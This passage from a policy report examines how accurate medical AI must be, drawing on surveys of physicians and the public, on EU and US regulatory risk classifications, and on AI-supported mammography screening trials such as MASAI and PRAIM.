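McCradden and colleagues give the example of Sepsis Watch, an American sepsis alert whose success depended heavily on nurses who urged care teams to respond. A hospital that bought the same software without assigning such nurses might see little benefit, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. On this view, a trial should test clinician oversight as well as the software. They also cite reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did no better than standard care.

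The framework gives no general error rate but does describe how to arrive at one. The trial of IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease, required a sensitivity above 75% and a specificity above 77.5%. Its investigators noted that ophthalmologists had achieved sensitivities of only 33% to 73% under similar conditions. Of these frameworks, the intervention ensemble is the most useful for setting standards, because it allows a trial to measure whether a nurse will catch the error. It is also expensive. If each hospital's staffing makes a different ensemble, a good result at one hospital may not carry over to another, and the poorest health systems are the least able to run their own trials.

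### What people say they would accept

Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, asked people for numbers. In 2025 they mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public in Sweden, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. The questionnaire described three situations: triage of chest pain, triage of sore throats, and detection of heart attacks on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each it gave the current human performance and asked how many cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer needlessly. The answers for chest pain were:

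| | Nurse's performance | Physicians' minimum for AI | Public's minimum for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred, of 100 emergencies | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Referred needlessly, of 100 other patients | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups also demanded better-than-human accuracy for sore throats and ECGs. All three situations involve people with symptoms, so the survey can't show whether people want a stricter standard for screening.

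Respondents could easily write down a zero, but a health service could never confirm that an AI had met that demand, because a study that finds no misses can't rule out a low rate of them. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson remarks that an AI can easily avoid missing any serious disease: "just make it say that everyone is sick". Such an AI would not meet the public's other demand, which allows needless referrals for only half of the patients without an emergency.

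Specialists' wishes can also be hard to reconcile. *Radiologists' Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* (Chu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) analysed 161 responses to a 2020 online survey. Most respondents chose a minimum sensitivity of 90% or 95%, while studies have reported radiologists' own sensitivity as between 74% and 96%. Among hypothetical systems, respondents preferred one with 99% sensitivity and 75% specificity. Yet 55% said they would tolerate fewer than five false alarms per cancer found. The preferred system could meet that limit only if at least about one scan in twenty showed cancer. If one in a hundred did, it would raise about 25 false alarms for each cancer found.

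Not every profession wants AI to outperform experts. *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* reports that 48% of cardiologists would accept AI comparable to the average clinician, and only 7% wanted it to exceed expert level.

People who had time to discuss the question also asked for less than the Swedish public did. The Health Foundation, a British charity, commissioned workshops with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff in March and April 2026. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that participants generally wanted AI to match or beat the clinician who would otherwise do the job, "given enough time in a real-world setting". If this means a clinician who isn't rushed, the standard is still higher than the care a stretched service provides. Participants also wanted stricter rules for diagnosis than for administrative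 tasks, and valued speed only once accuracy and oversight were assured. Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care*, conclude that support depends on strong safeguards. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), one principle from the workshops is that AI should not worsen care for any group. Taken strictly, that would rule out software that improves care for most patients but makes it slightly worse for a few.

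Larger polls provide more evidence about oversight than about error rates. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a survey of 8,000 people in the UK, 70% of whom considered a human check on AI outputs more important than getting test results as quickly as possible. The pollsters told half the sample that staff would check the AI's decisions and the other half that they would not. Support for using AI was markedly lower in the group told there would be no checks, especially for diagnosis and treatment. But only 55% thought it more important to always get health advice from a person than to get it quickly. Many people who want a clinician to check a diagnosis may therefore accept quick advice without a clinician.

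Smaller studies suggest that people do consider who can catch an error. In focus groups for the National Commission, the acceptability of an error depended on its consequences, the chance of detecting and correcting it, and who would be affected. People with learning disabilities were much stricter than other participants about what error was acceptable. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) includes a study of 50 Australian women aged 50 to 74, who broadly accepted AI in breast screening if humans stayed involved and the AI performed well.

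### Should AI have to beat humans?

Supporters of a stricter standard for AI argue that its errors can affect many patients, because hospitals that run the same program share its weaknesses. A lower average error rate doesn't remove those weaknesses. Monitoring the software and being able to switch it off would limit the harm more directly.

Accountability is another reason. *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), an American survey, found that 66.0% of the public and 57.3% of physicians held the physician responsible for errors in care delivered with AI. If no physician is involved, an injured patient may not know whom to hold responsible. Fewer errors would mean fewer such patients, but those who were still injured would need a rule on who pays.

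Public trust is a better reason for a stricter standard, at least in screening. In the earlier programme, with 600 cancers per 100,000 people, one extra percentage point of sensitivity finds six more cancers. If distrust of AI kept 1% of women away, the programme would find about five fewer. A health service might therefore sensibly hold AI to a higher standard than its radiologists for a few years, if it had evidence that women would otherwise stop attending.

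The case against a stricter standard for AI starts with the failures of ordinary care. In *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, Rowe (2026) puts diagnostic error in primary care at 10–15%, points to deaths from delayed care, and argues that if the possibility of error disqualifies AI, it should disqualify the existing system too. This is a good reply to anyone who objects only that AI might make mistakes, but it doesn't show that a particular chatbot is good enough. That would require error rates for the chatbot and for doctors with similar patients. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* adds that even modest accuracy can be useful if it eases workloads or extends access to care.

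The Swedish chest-pain figures illustrate how a stricter standard can lead to more missed emergencies. If 100 of 1,000 callers had an emergency, the nurse would miss 16 of them and refer 594 callers needlessly. An AI that missed 10 and referred 450 needlessly would be better on both counts, but neither the physicians nor the public would accept it. If a service with 10,000 such calls a year waited two years for a better version, it would miss 120 more emergencies than it would have with the rejected AI, and some of those patients might die.

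The objection to switching is that the AI and the nurse would miss different people. If their errors are unrelated, the AI catches about 14 emergencies that the nurse would have missed, and misses about 8 that the nurse would have caught. The switch leaves those 8 people worse off. Someone who gives double weight to harm caused by the switch would reject this AI, since 8.4 doubled is more than 14.4, but would accept one that missed eight emergencies in total. The physicians' demand for 95% makes sense only if harm caused by the switch counts between three and four times as much as harm prevented, and no finite weight can justify the public's demand for 100%.

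Where there is no nurse, nobody loses a diagnosis they would otherwise have had, so this reason for a stricter standard does not apply. Missed cases then do harm mainly if the AI's all-clear stops people from seeking help. False alarms still do harm, and a stopgap may become permanent because a government with software to read its X-rays sees less need to train radiologists. A health service that accepts weaker software because a district has no specialist should therefore have to justify the decision again once the district has one.

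## How do regulators sort medical AI by risk and by user?

Regulators usually consider how much harm a product could do before they consider how accurate it is. The resulting risk class largely determines who reviews the software, what studies the maker must supply and what checks continue after it goes on sale. Because the class depends on the intended use, one model can fall into several classes. The main schemes are an international grid, the European Union's rules for devices and for AI, and the American test of whether software is a medical device at all. The FDA is also considering a framework for generative AI, which produces new text or images in response to a user's input.

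### The international grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that tries to align their rules, published a risk grid for medical software in 2014. The grid has no legal force, but regulators have drawn on it when writing their own rules. It assigns software to a category based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output influences care, with Category IV carrying the most risk.

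| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate and timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious harm. It is serious if accuracy still matters a great deal, but the disease is often curable and the user normally has enough time to notice a wrong recommendation. It is non-serious if an error is unlikely to have irreversible consequences.

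An output "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on it immediately or soon, and this includes screening for a disease. It "drives" care if it aids a diagnosis, sorts patients by urgency or picks up early signs of illness. It only "informs" care if it lists options or gathers information without prompting any near-term action. Software that diagnoses a stroke from a brain scan is therefore in category IV. Software that moves suspected strokes to the top of a radiologist's list is in category III, and software that lists treatment options once a doctor has diagnosed the stroke is in category II.

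The type of user can change the software's category, even though the grid has no row or column for it. If lay people use software for a serious condition without professional support, the IMDRF treats the condition as critical. So a tool that helps a doctor spot early signs of a serious disease is in category II, but it moves up to category III if patients use it alone. This rule reflects the argument that patients are less able to catch a mistake.

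The grid's weak point is that it relies on the maker's description of the output's role. A maker can lower the category by one by writing "aids diagnosis" instead of "diagnoses". If doctors then follow the output almost every time, the lower category is based on more checking than they actually do.

### Rule 11 and the EU AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Under its Rule 11, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient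 in immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I.

Read literally, Rule 11 would put much software in class III, since almost any wrong decision about a dangerous disease could lead to death. The Medical Device Coordination Group, through which national authorities agree on guidance, softens the rule by using the IMDRF grid. It matches category IV to class III, category III to class IIb, and categories I and II to class IIa. Rule 11 does not distinguish between doctors and patients as users, so the user affects the class only if a change of user changes the harm that a wrong decision could do.

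Makers of ordinary class I software can themselves declare that it meets the rules. From class IIa upwards, a notified body has to assess the software. A notified body is an independent organisation, designated by a national authority, that audits the maker's quality system and technical documents.

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, uses the same dividing line. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. Because Rule 11 puts software for diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or above, nearly all such AI is high-risk, whether it assesses acne or strokes. The Act also separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep logs and design it so that people can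 oversee it.

The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone that date to 2 August 2028 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. They also agreed to postpone the duties for the separate list, which includes emergency triage, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Medical AI is still regulated during the delay because the Medical Device Regulation already applies.

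In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device rules to loosen Rule 11 and move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly. Device makers had complained about having to satisfy two overlapping laws. Neither change takes effect unless the Parliament and the member states adopt it.

### When American law exempts decision support

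In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. As the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains, this definition applies to AI too, although the FDA does not typically regulate administrative tools such as scheduling software. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

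1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system, such as an ECG.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

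In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance that updated its reading of these conditions, including how they apply to software that gives a single recommendation. Under the agency's 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer several options to meet the third condition, which could encourage makers to add inferior alternatives just to qualify. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition.

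Such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could reverse its policy. The American Hospital Association supports the new policy and has asked the FDA to make the flexibility permanent in its guidance instead of leaving it to enforcement discretion.

Software for time-critical decisions falls outside the exemption, because a clinician who must act within minutes is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. On this reading, a sepsis alert is a device even if it uses only the patient's record and explains its score clearly. Software that suggests a long-term blood pressure drug at a routine appointment is much more likely to qualify for the exemption.

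The FDA expects the maker to make independent review possible by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits, what data it uses, and how it reaches and validates its recommendations. The professional should also be able to see whether important information about the patient is missing. This condition concerns whether the software allows review, so a doctor who accepts the recommendation without reading the explanation does not turn the product into a device.

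Language models do not clearly meet this condition. If a model attaches a guideline passage to its advice, a doctor can compare the two, but it is harder to check why the model chose that passage or whether it left out another that contradicts the advice.

Software for patients does not qualify for the exemption, because the third and fourth conditions both refer to a health professional. A program that reads a list of medicines and recommends a change of dose, citing the guideline, may be exempt when a pharmacist uses it. If the maker sells it to patients for the same purpose, it is a device, even though its error rate has not changed. Some consumer products avoid device regulation by other routes, chiefly as general wellness products.

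If software counts as a device, the FDA assigns it to class I, II or III. Most AI devices are in class II. Their makers usually get clearance by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no suitable product exists, the maker can ask the FDA to create a new classification. The riskiest devices, in class III, generally need premarket approval.

### The FDA's two axes for generative AI

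On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper does not set policy; the agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legislation.

The agency's usual way of testing software is to run it on a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes the paper's concern that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. The paper therefore suggests judging each function of a product on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four positions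 on it:

| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | A risk score for a future cardiovascular event |
| Informational, action-directing | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised by a health professional | Starting a set of clinical orders under a doctor's supervision |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Prescribing a drug without supervision |

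The second axis is the harm that could result if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Products that act with the same degree of independence can differ on this axis. Crowell & Moring contrast software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat with software that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The stroke software carries more risk even if supervision is similar.

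In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the axes with ISO 14971, the risk management standard that device makers already use. That standard combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software becomes more independent, fewer people check it and harm becomes more likely. But the first axis would place supervised software lower even if the supervising doctor approved every order without reading it.

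The risk level of a generative AI tool can also change during use. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a conversational tool that starts with general information and becomes more directive as the exchange continues. A maker who tested only the first reply would rate the tool's risk too low. The paper also treats informing and directing as ends of a continuum, and does not accept that a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes directive advice less directive.

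Some outputs may deserve more scrutiny even if they contain no recommendation. According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA is considering ranking laboratory diagnostics, measurement and signal processing as higher risk because users often can't verify the results. A doctor can reject a treatment suggestion they disagree with, but may have no way to check a blood value that the software has estimated.

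### Should software for patients face stricter controls?

The discussion paper raises this question but does not answer it. The argument for stricter controls is that patients may be less able than professionals to judge whether an output is reliable. Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA links this to the independent-review condition in the decision-support exemption. The agency asks a similar question about generalists who use software in a specialist's field, which suggests it sees a user's ability to check an output as a matter of degree. For example, a family doctor may be better than a patient at checking advice about a rare skin disease, but worse than a dermatologist.

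Many organisations replied before the 19 October deadline, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from a large business lobby, opposes presuming that a function is riskier because its user is a patient. It contrasts a tool that gathers information to discuss at a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. In its view, the risk depends on what happens between the output and the clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output.

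The FDA and the Chamber disagree less than they appear to, because the FDA's concern and the Chamber's test both depend on whether someone competent will check the advice. If a clinician will see the information before anyone acts on it, the Chamber's argument for lighter controls is convincing. A symptom chatbot usually has no such clinician, so urgent advice to patients would be riskier than the same advice to doctors under the Chamber's test too. A presumption would still matter in practice, because the maker would have to show that someone reviews the output, instead of the regulator having to show that nobody does.

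The Chamber also wants the FDA to count both under-triage and over-triage as harms. It also worries that, under a grid, a small change in wording can move a product into a much heavier set of requirements. Makers might then design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber asks for objective criteria with worked examples.

The AMA has called for the FDA to oversee generative AI in proportion to its risk, while protecting patients and supporting responsible innovation. This is compatible with the two axes, but policies the AMA adopted in June 2026 go further. Under them, AI should assist rather than decide autonomously, and physician oversight is essential whenever AI is used in patient care. Taken literally, these policies would rule out full autonomy even for harmless tasks and leave little room for chatbots that advise patients directly.

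Health-care providers commented on responsibility as well as risk. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because, they say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This reasoning is hard to dispute for testing before sale, since few clinics could test a language model thoroughly, but it is less clear for errors that arise from local staffing or workflow, which the maker may never see.

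Even if the FDA adopts the axes, a developer could not yet use them to work out what to submit. Covington, another law firm, notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid calls for, or how the grid relates to classes I to III. Covington adds that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

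The paper also discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would get products to patients sooner, but the first users would bear more of the risk. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed this trade in some cases, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it.

### One skin-lesion classifier, three uses

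A program could take a photograph of a mole and estimate the probability that it is melanoma, a skin cancer that can kill if it spreads. In a screening programme, a technician would photograph healthy adults' moles, and the software would clear people with low scores without a doctor looking at the images. As a doctor's aid, it would give its score to a doctor who is already examining a suspicious mole and will decide whether to remove it. As a phone app, it would let people photograph their own moles and tell them either that the risk is low or that they should see a doctor.

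The classes below are the most likely results, since regulators decide each case on the maker's exact claims.

| Scheme | Screening programme | Doctor's aid | Phone app |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDRF grid | IV | III | IV, or III if it only urges people to see a doctor |
| EU Rule 11, with guidance | Class III | Class IIb | Class III or IIb |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| US decision-support exemption | No, it analyses an image | No, it analyses an image | No, it analyses an image and the user is a patient |
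| US device class | New classification or full approval | Probably class II | New classification or full approval |
| FDA discussion paper: independence | Fully autonomous | Informational | Informational, action-directing |
| FDA discussion paper: consequences | Severe | Severe | Severe |

The last two rows would apply only if the program used generative AI. The discussion paper does not cover conventional classifiers that produce only a score.

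The doctor's aid ranks lowest on the IMDRF grid because a doctor combines the score with an examination. In one of its examples, the IMDRF places software that supplies pictures and growth data to help a health professional judge a skin lesion in category III. The European class is less certain. A missed melanoma could be fatal even with a doctor involved, so a strict reader of Rule 11 could argue for class III. A false alarm may lead to needless surgery, and the possibility of surgery is enough for class IIb.

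Two products for assessing skin lesions fit this pattern. In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that uses light to assess lesions, as a class II device. It is meant for physicians who are not dermatologists to use only on lesions that already look suspicious. That classification would not automatically cover a programme for healthy people or a phone app. In Europe, the British company Skin Analytics announced in 2025 that its skin cancer software DERM had received class III certification for use without a doctor reviewing each case.

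The all-clear is the app's most important output, because some people who are told that a mole is low-risk will cancel an appointment they would have kept. If the app only ever urges people to see a doctor, its errors are mainly false alarms, although users may still feel reassured when it gives no warning. On the FDA's first axis, however, the app ranks below the screening programme because the patient still decides what to do. That ranking makes sense only if the patient can judge the advice, so the question about patient-facing functions could affect this product more than either axis.

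The program does not qualify for the US exemption in any of the three uses because it analyses an image. If it worked from a written description of the mole instead, the exemption would depend on the user. A program for doctors might be exempt if it cited a guideline and the doctor could review its reasoning, but the same program for patients would be a device.

Prevalence is not a factor in any of these schemes, although it strongly affected the acceptable error rate in the earlier calculations. The screening version may be in a higher class than the doctor's aid because nobody reviews its all-clears, not because it would raise far more false alarms per cancer. The difference in false alarms should become apparent later, when the maker tests the software on the intended population and reviewers weigh its benefits against its harms.

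### Why a risk class seldom comes with an error limit

A higher risk class generally means more evidence and closer supervision, but not usually a particular sensitivity. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, with no fixed minimum, and makes the manufacturer declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Two class III products could therefore both be acceptable with very different error rates if one detects a disease that doctors find easily and the other a disease they usually miss.

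The FDA's discussion paper is no more specific. It suggests measuring devices against preset performance criteria, but Lenz objects that the paper does not explain how a maker should derive those criteria for software whose outputs vary. Lenz argues that the agency should settle how to derive them before it discusses risk levels and test methods. Otherwise, a maker might know that it needs a clinical study but not what result would count as success.

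Regulators can set minimum accuracy requirements when a technology is mature enough. In 2017 the FDA did this for rapid influenza tests after some had performed poorly. Measured against a molecular test, a rapid test must have a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 95%. All these tests do the same job, and laboratories have a reliable reference to compare them with. Medical AI products vary much more in their tasks, users and comparators, so the maker usually proposes a performance target for its own study and has to persuade reviewers that it is high enough.

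## How few radiologists need to read a screening mammogram that AI has read?

The best evidence supports having one radiologist read most mammograms and two read the most suspicious ones. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this arrangement and followed the women long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. Software may also be able to clear low-risk scans safely without a radiologist, but studies of that arrangement provide much less evidence about missed cancers.

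### Double reading and interval cancers

European screening programmes generally use double reading, in which two radiologists look at each mammogram independently. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets the all-clear. If either does, the mammogram can go to a consensus meeting or to arbitration, where radiologists look again and decide whether to dismiss the finding or recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy.

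*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study within the German screening programme. For every 1,000 women screened, radiologists discussed 118 at a consensus meeting, recalled 42, took biopsies from 10 and diagnosed breast cancer in 6.

Double reading therefore takes a lot of time from scarce radiologists, who spend most of it on healthy women's mammograms. It also misses cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected only 70–72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

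Screening programmes learn how many cancers they missed mainly by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening round. If AI misses tumours that a second radiologist would have seen, some of them should later be diagnosed as interval cancers. The number of cancers detected at screening would not reveal these missed tumours, and it can also rise because screening finds harmless ones.

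Some interval cancers are fast-growing tumours that appear between screening rounds rather than cancers that readers missed. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues had two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sort them into those with no sign of cancer, those with minimal signs and those where the first readers had missed a cancer. A randomised trial largely avoids the need for such sorting because fast-growing tumours should be about equally common in both groups. Counting interval cancers still underestimates misses, because a missed tumour that grows slowly may cause no symptoms before the next round.

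### Four ways to divide the reading

A programme can keep both radiologists and give them AI as an aid. This leaves the number of readings unchanged, and the radiologists can catch the cancers that the software misses as well as its false alarms, provided they don't rely on it too much. In PRAIM, the software tagged unsuspicious scans as normal. It also had a "safety net", which alerted radiologists when they dismissed a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious. The safety net alerted radiologists for 2,233 women, and they changed their assessment for 1,077 of them, 204 of whom had cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged as normal.

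AI can also replace the second radiologist. The software and one radiologist read every scan independently, and radiologists settle any disagreement in a consensus meeting. The remaining radiologist can catch a cancer that the software misses, but nobody catches one that both miss. The consensus meeting can discard false alarms from either. In ScreenTrustCAD, which compared both methods on the same 55,581 women, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

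British results for AI as a reader are mixed. IT Brief UK's *AI tool boosts NHS breast cancer screening accuracy* (2026) reports that an experimental Google system identified 25% of the interval cancers that ordinary screening had missed. But AuntMinnieEurope's *Study* reports that radiologists in Derby found that AI software recalled more women and missed significantly more cancers than human readers did. A good result for one product is therefore weak evidence that another will perform well.

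In the third arrangement, AI scores each scan first. Two radiologists then read the scans with high scores, and one radiologist reads each of the rest. A radiologist still sees every scan and can catch a cancer that the software scored too low, but for most women, no second radiologist checks for the first one's mistakes.

Finally, the software can clear low-risk scans by itself and leave radiologists to read the others. Radiologists can still reject false alarms among those, but they cannot catch a cancer in a scan that the software has cleared.

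### One radiologist for most women: the MASAI trial

MASAI tested the third arrangement at four sites in south-west Sweden (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. It assigned them after the X-ray, so neither the women nor the staff who took the images knew which group each woman was in, but the radiologists did.

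The software, Transpara, gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. Scans with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and all others to one. Radiologists could see the score from the start, and for scores of 8 and above they could also display marks around suspicious areas after examining the scan themselves. The investigators wanted the scores to make radiologists more hesitant to recall women with low scores and less likely to overlook cancers in scans with high scores.

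| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | about 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | about 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

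Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, about 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07. They found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. The recall rate was slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading increased interval cancers by more than the allowed 20%. Gommers and colleagues found that it passed narrowly, but they did not prove that it reduces interval cancers. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of the molecular types with a poorer outlook (43 against 59).

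The software marked the riskiest 1% or so of scans, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of them. If they had recalled every woman whose scan was marked, there would have been many more false alarms.

The trial can't show whether the extra cancers came from the scores, the marks or the extra attention to risky scans, because the AI group had all three. It also used only one software product and one make of X-ray machine. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms, so a programme with less experienced staff may not get the same result from a single reader. A programme would also need some spare capacity for double reading, since the software failed to score 0.7% of scans.

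### What PRAIM can and cannot add

PRAIM covered a wider range of conditions, with 461,818 women, 119 radiologists, 12 sites and five makes of X-ray machine. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI than without it (6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7) and did not recall more women (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3).

But women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the viewing software with the AI, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers had used it. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because their usual software had better tools for comparing images. The scans in the two groups therefore differed before anyone read them.

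Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. They gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and how the software had tagged them. The correction made a large difference. Before it, detection was only 6.4 per 1,000 with AI against 6.0 without. The recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, so the finding that AI did not raise recalls depends entirely on the correction.

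The researchers checked their method with simulations and with a placebo analysis, which found almost no effect where there should have been none. These checks make the result credible, but no method can correct for factors that nobody recorded, such as a radiologist's hunch that a particular scan needed the AI viewer. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara, which makes the software.

PRAIM also cannot show whether AI led to fewer missed cancers, because its published results do not include interval cancers. Two radiologists read every scan, so the study did not test whether one would be enough. PRAIM is useful evidence for using AI as an aid in a busy national programme, but the case for removing a reader depends much more on MASAI.

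### Clearing scans with no radiologist

The most direct test is a Spanish study, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026), which included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. Each woman's scan went through both ordinary double reading and a parallel strategy in which AI excluded low-risk scans and radiologists read the rest with AI support.

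Under the AI strategy, radiologists read about a third of the scans. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that detection and recalls both rose by about 15%, with detection rising from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose more than the trial allowed. Both increases came from standard mammograms, while detection and recalls stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

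Every woman's scans were read both ways, so differences between women can't explain the result. This paired design also protected the participants, because two radiologists still read the scans that the AI would have cleared. But without two separate groups, the trial can't compare interval cancers as MASAI did.

Eisemann and colleagues used the PRAIM data to estimate what would have happened if no radiologist had read the 57% of scans that the software tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose scans were tagged as normal and found the 20 cancers mentioned earlier. Without a radiologist reading those scans, the programme would have missed the 20 cancers and avoided 1,885 false alarms, or about 94 false alarms avoided for each cancer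 missed.

If a missed cancer is worse than 94 false alarms, these figures support keeping the radiologist, at least before considering reading time. Clearing the 57% of scans tagged normal without a radiologist would save considerable time, about 43% by a rough calculation. The saving is less than 57% because those scans were quicker to read, taking 39 seconds on average compared with 67 for the others.

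The estimate counts only cancers that radiologists found among the scans that the AI tagged as normal. Any that both missed would appear later as interval cancers. The estimate also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they do now, although a much higher share of those would show cancer.

### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the women. The UK National Screening Committee's *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) warns that software that finds more such cancers could cause needless treatment and anxiety, and so shift the balance between harm and benefit.

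Much of the concern is about ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct. Only some cases become invasive. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and 23 were in situ. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade DCIS, and about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, which is reassuring. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

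PRAIM gives more reason for concern. About 60% of the extra cancers detected (one per 1,000 women) were DCIS, and the increase in invasive cancers was small enough that it could be due to chance. Detection of grade I invasive cancers rose by 30%, while detection of grade III, the most aggressive, fell by 29%. Although the fall was only just statistically significant and may reflect bias that the adjustment did not remove, it is the opposite of what screening is meant to achieve.

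*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, treats MASAI's extra cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but the interval cancers are a reason for caution. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening round, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had about 11 fewer, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval, a 35% reduction, implies only about 33 fewer. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at the next round or later, or not at all.

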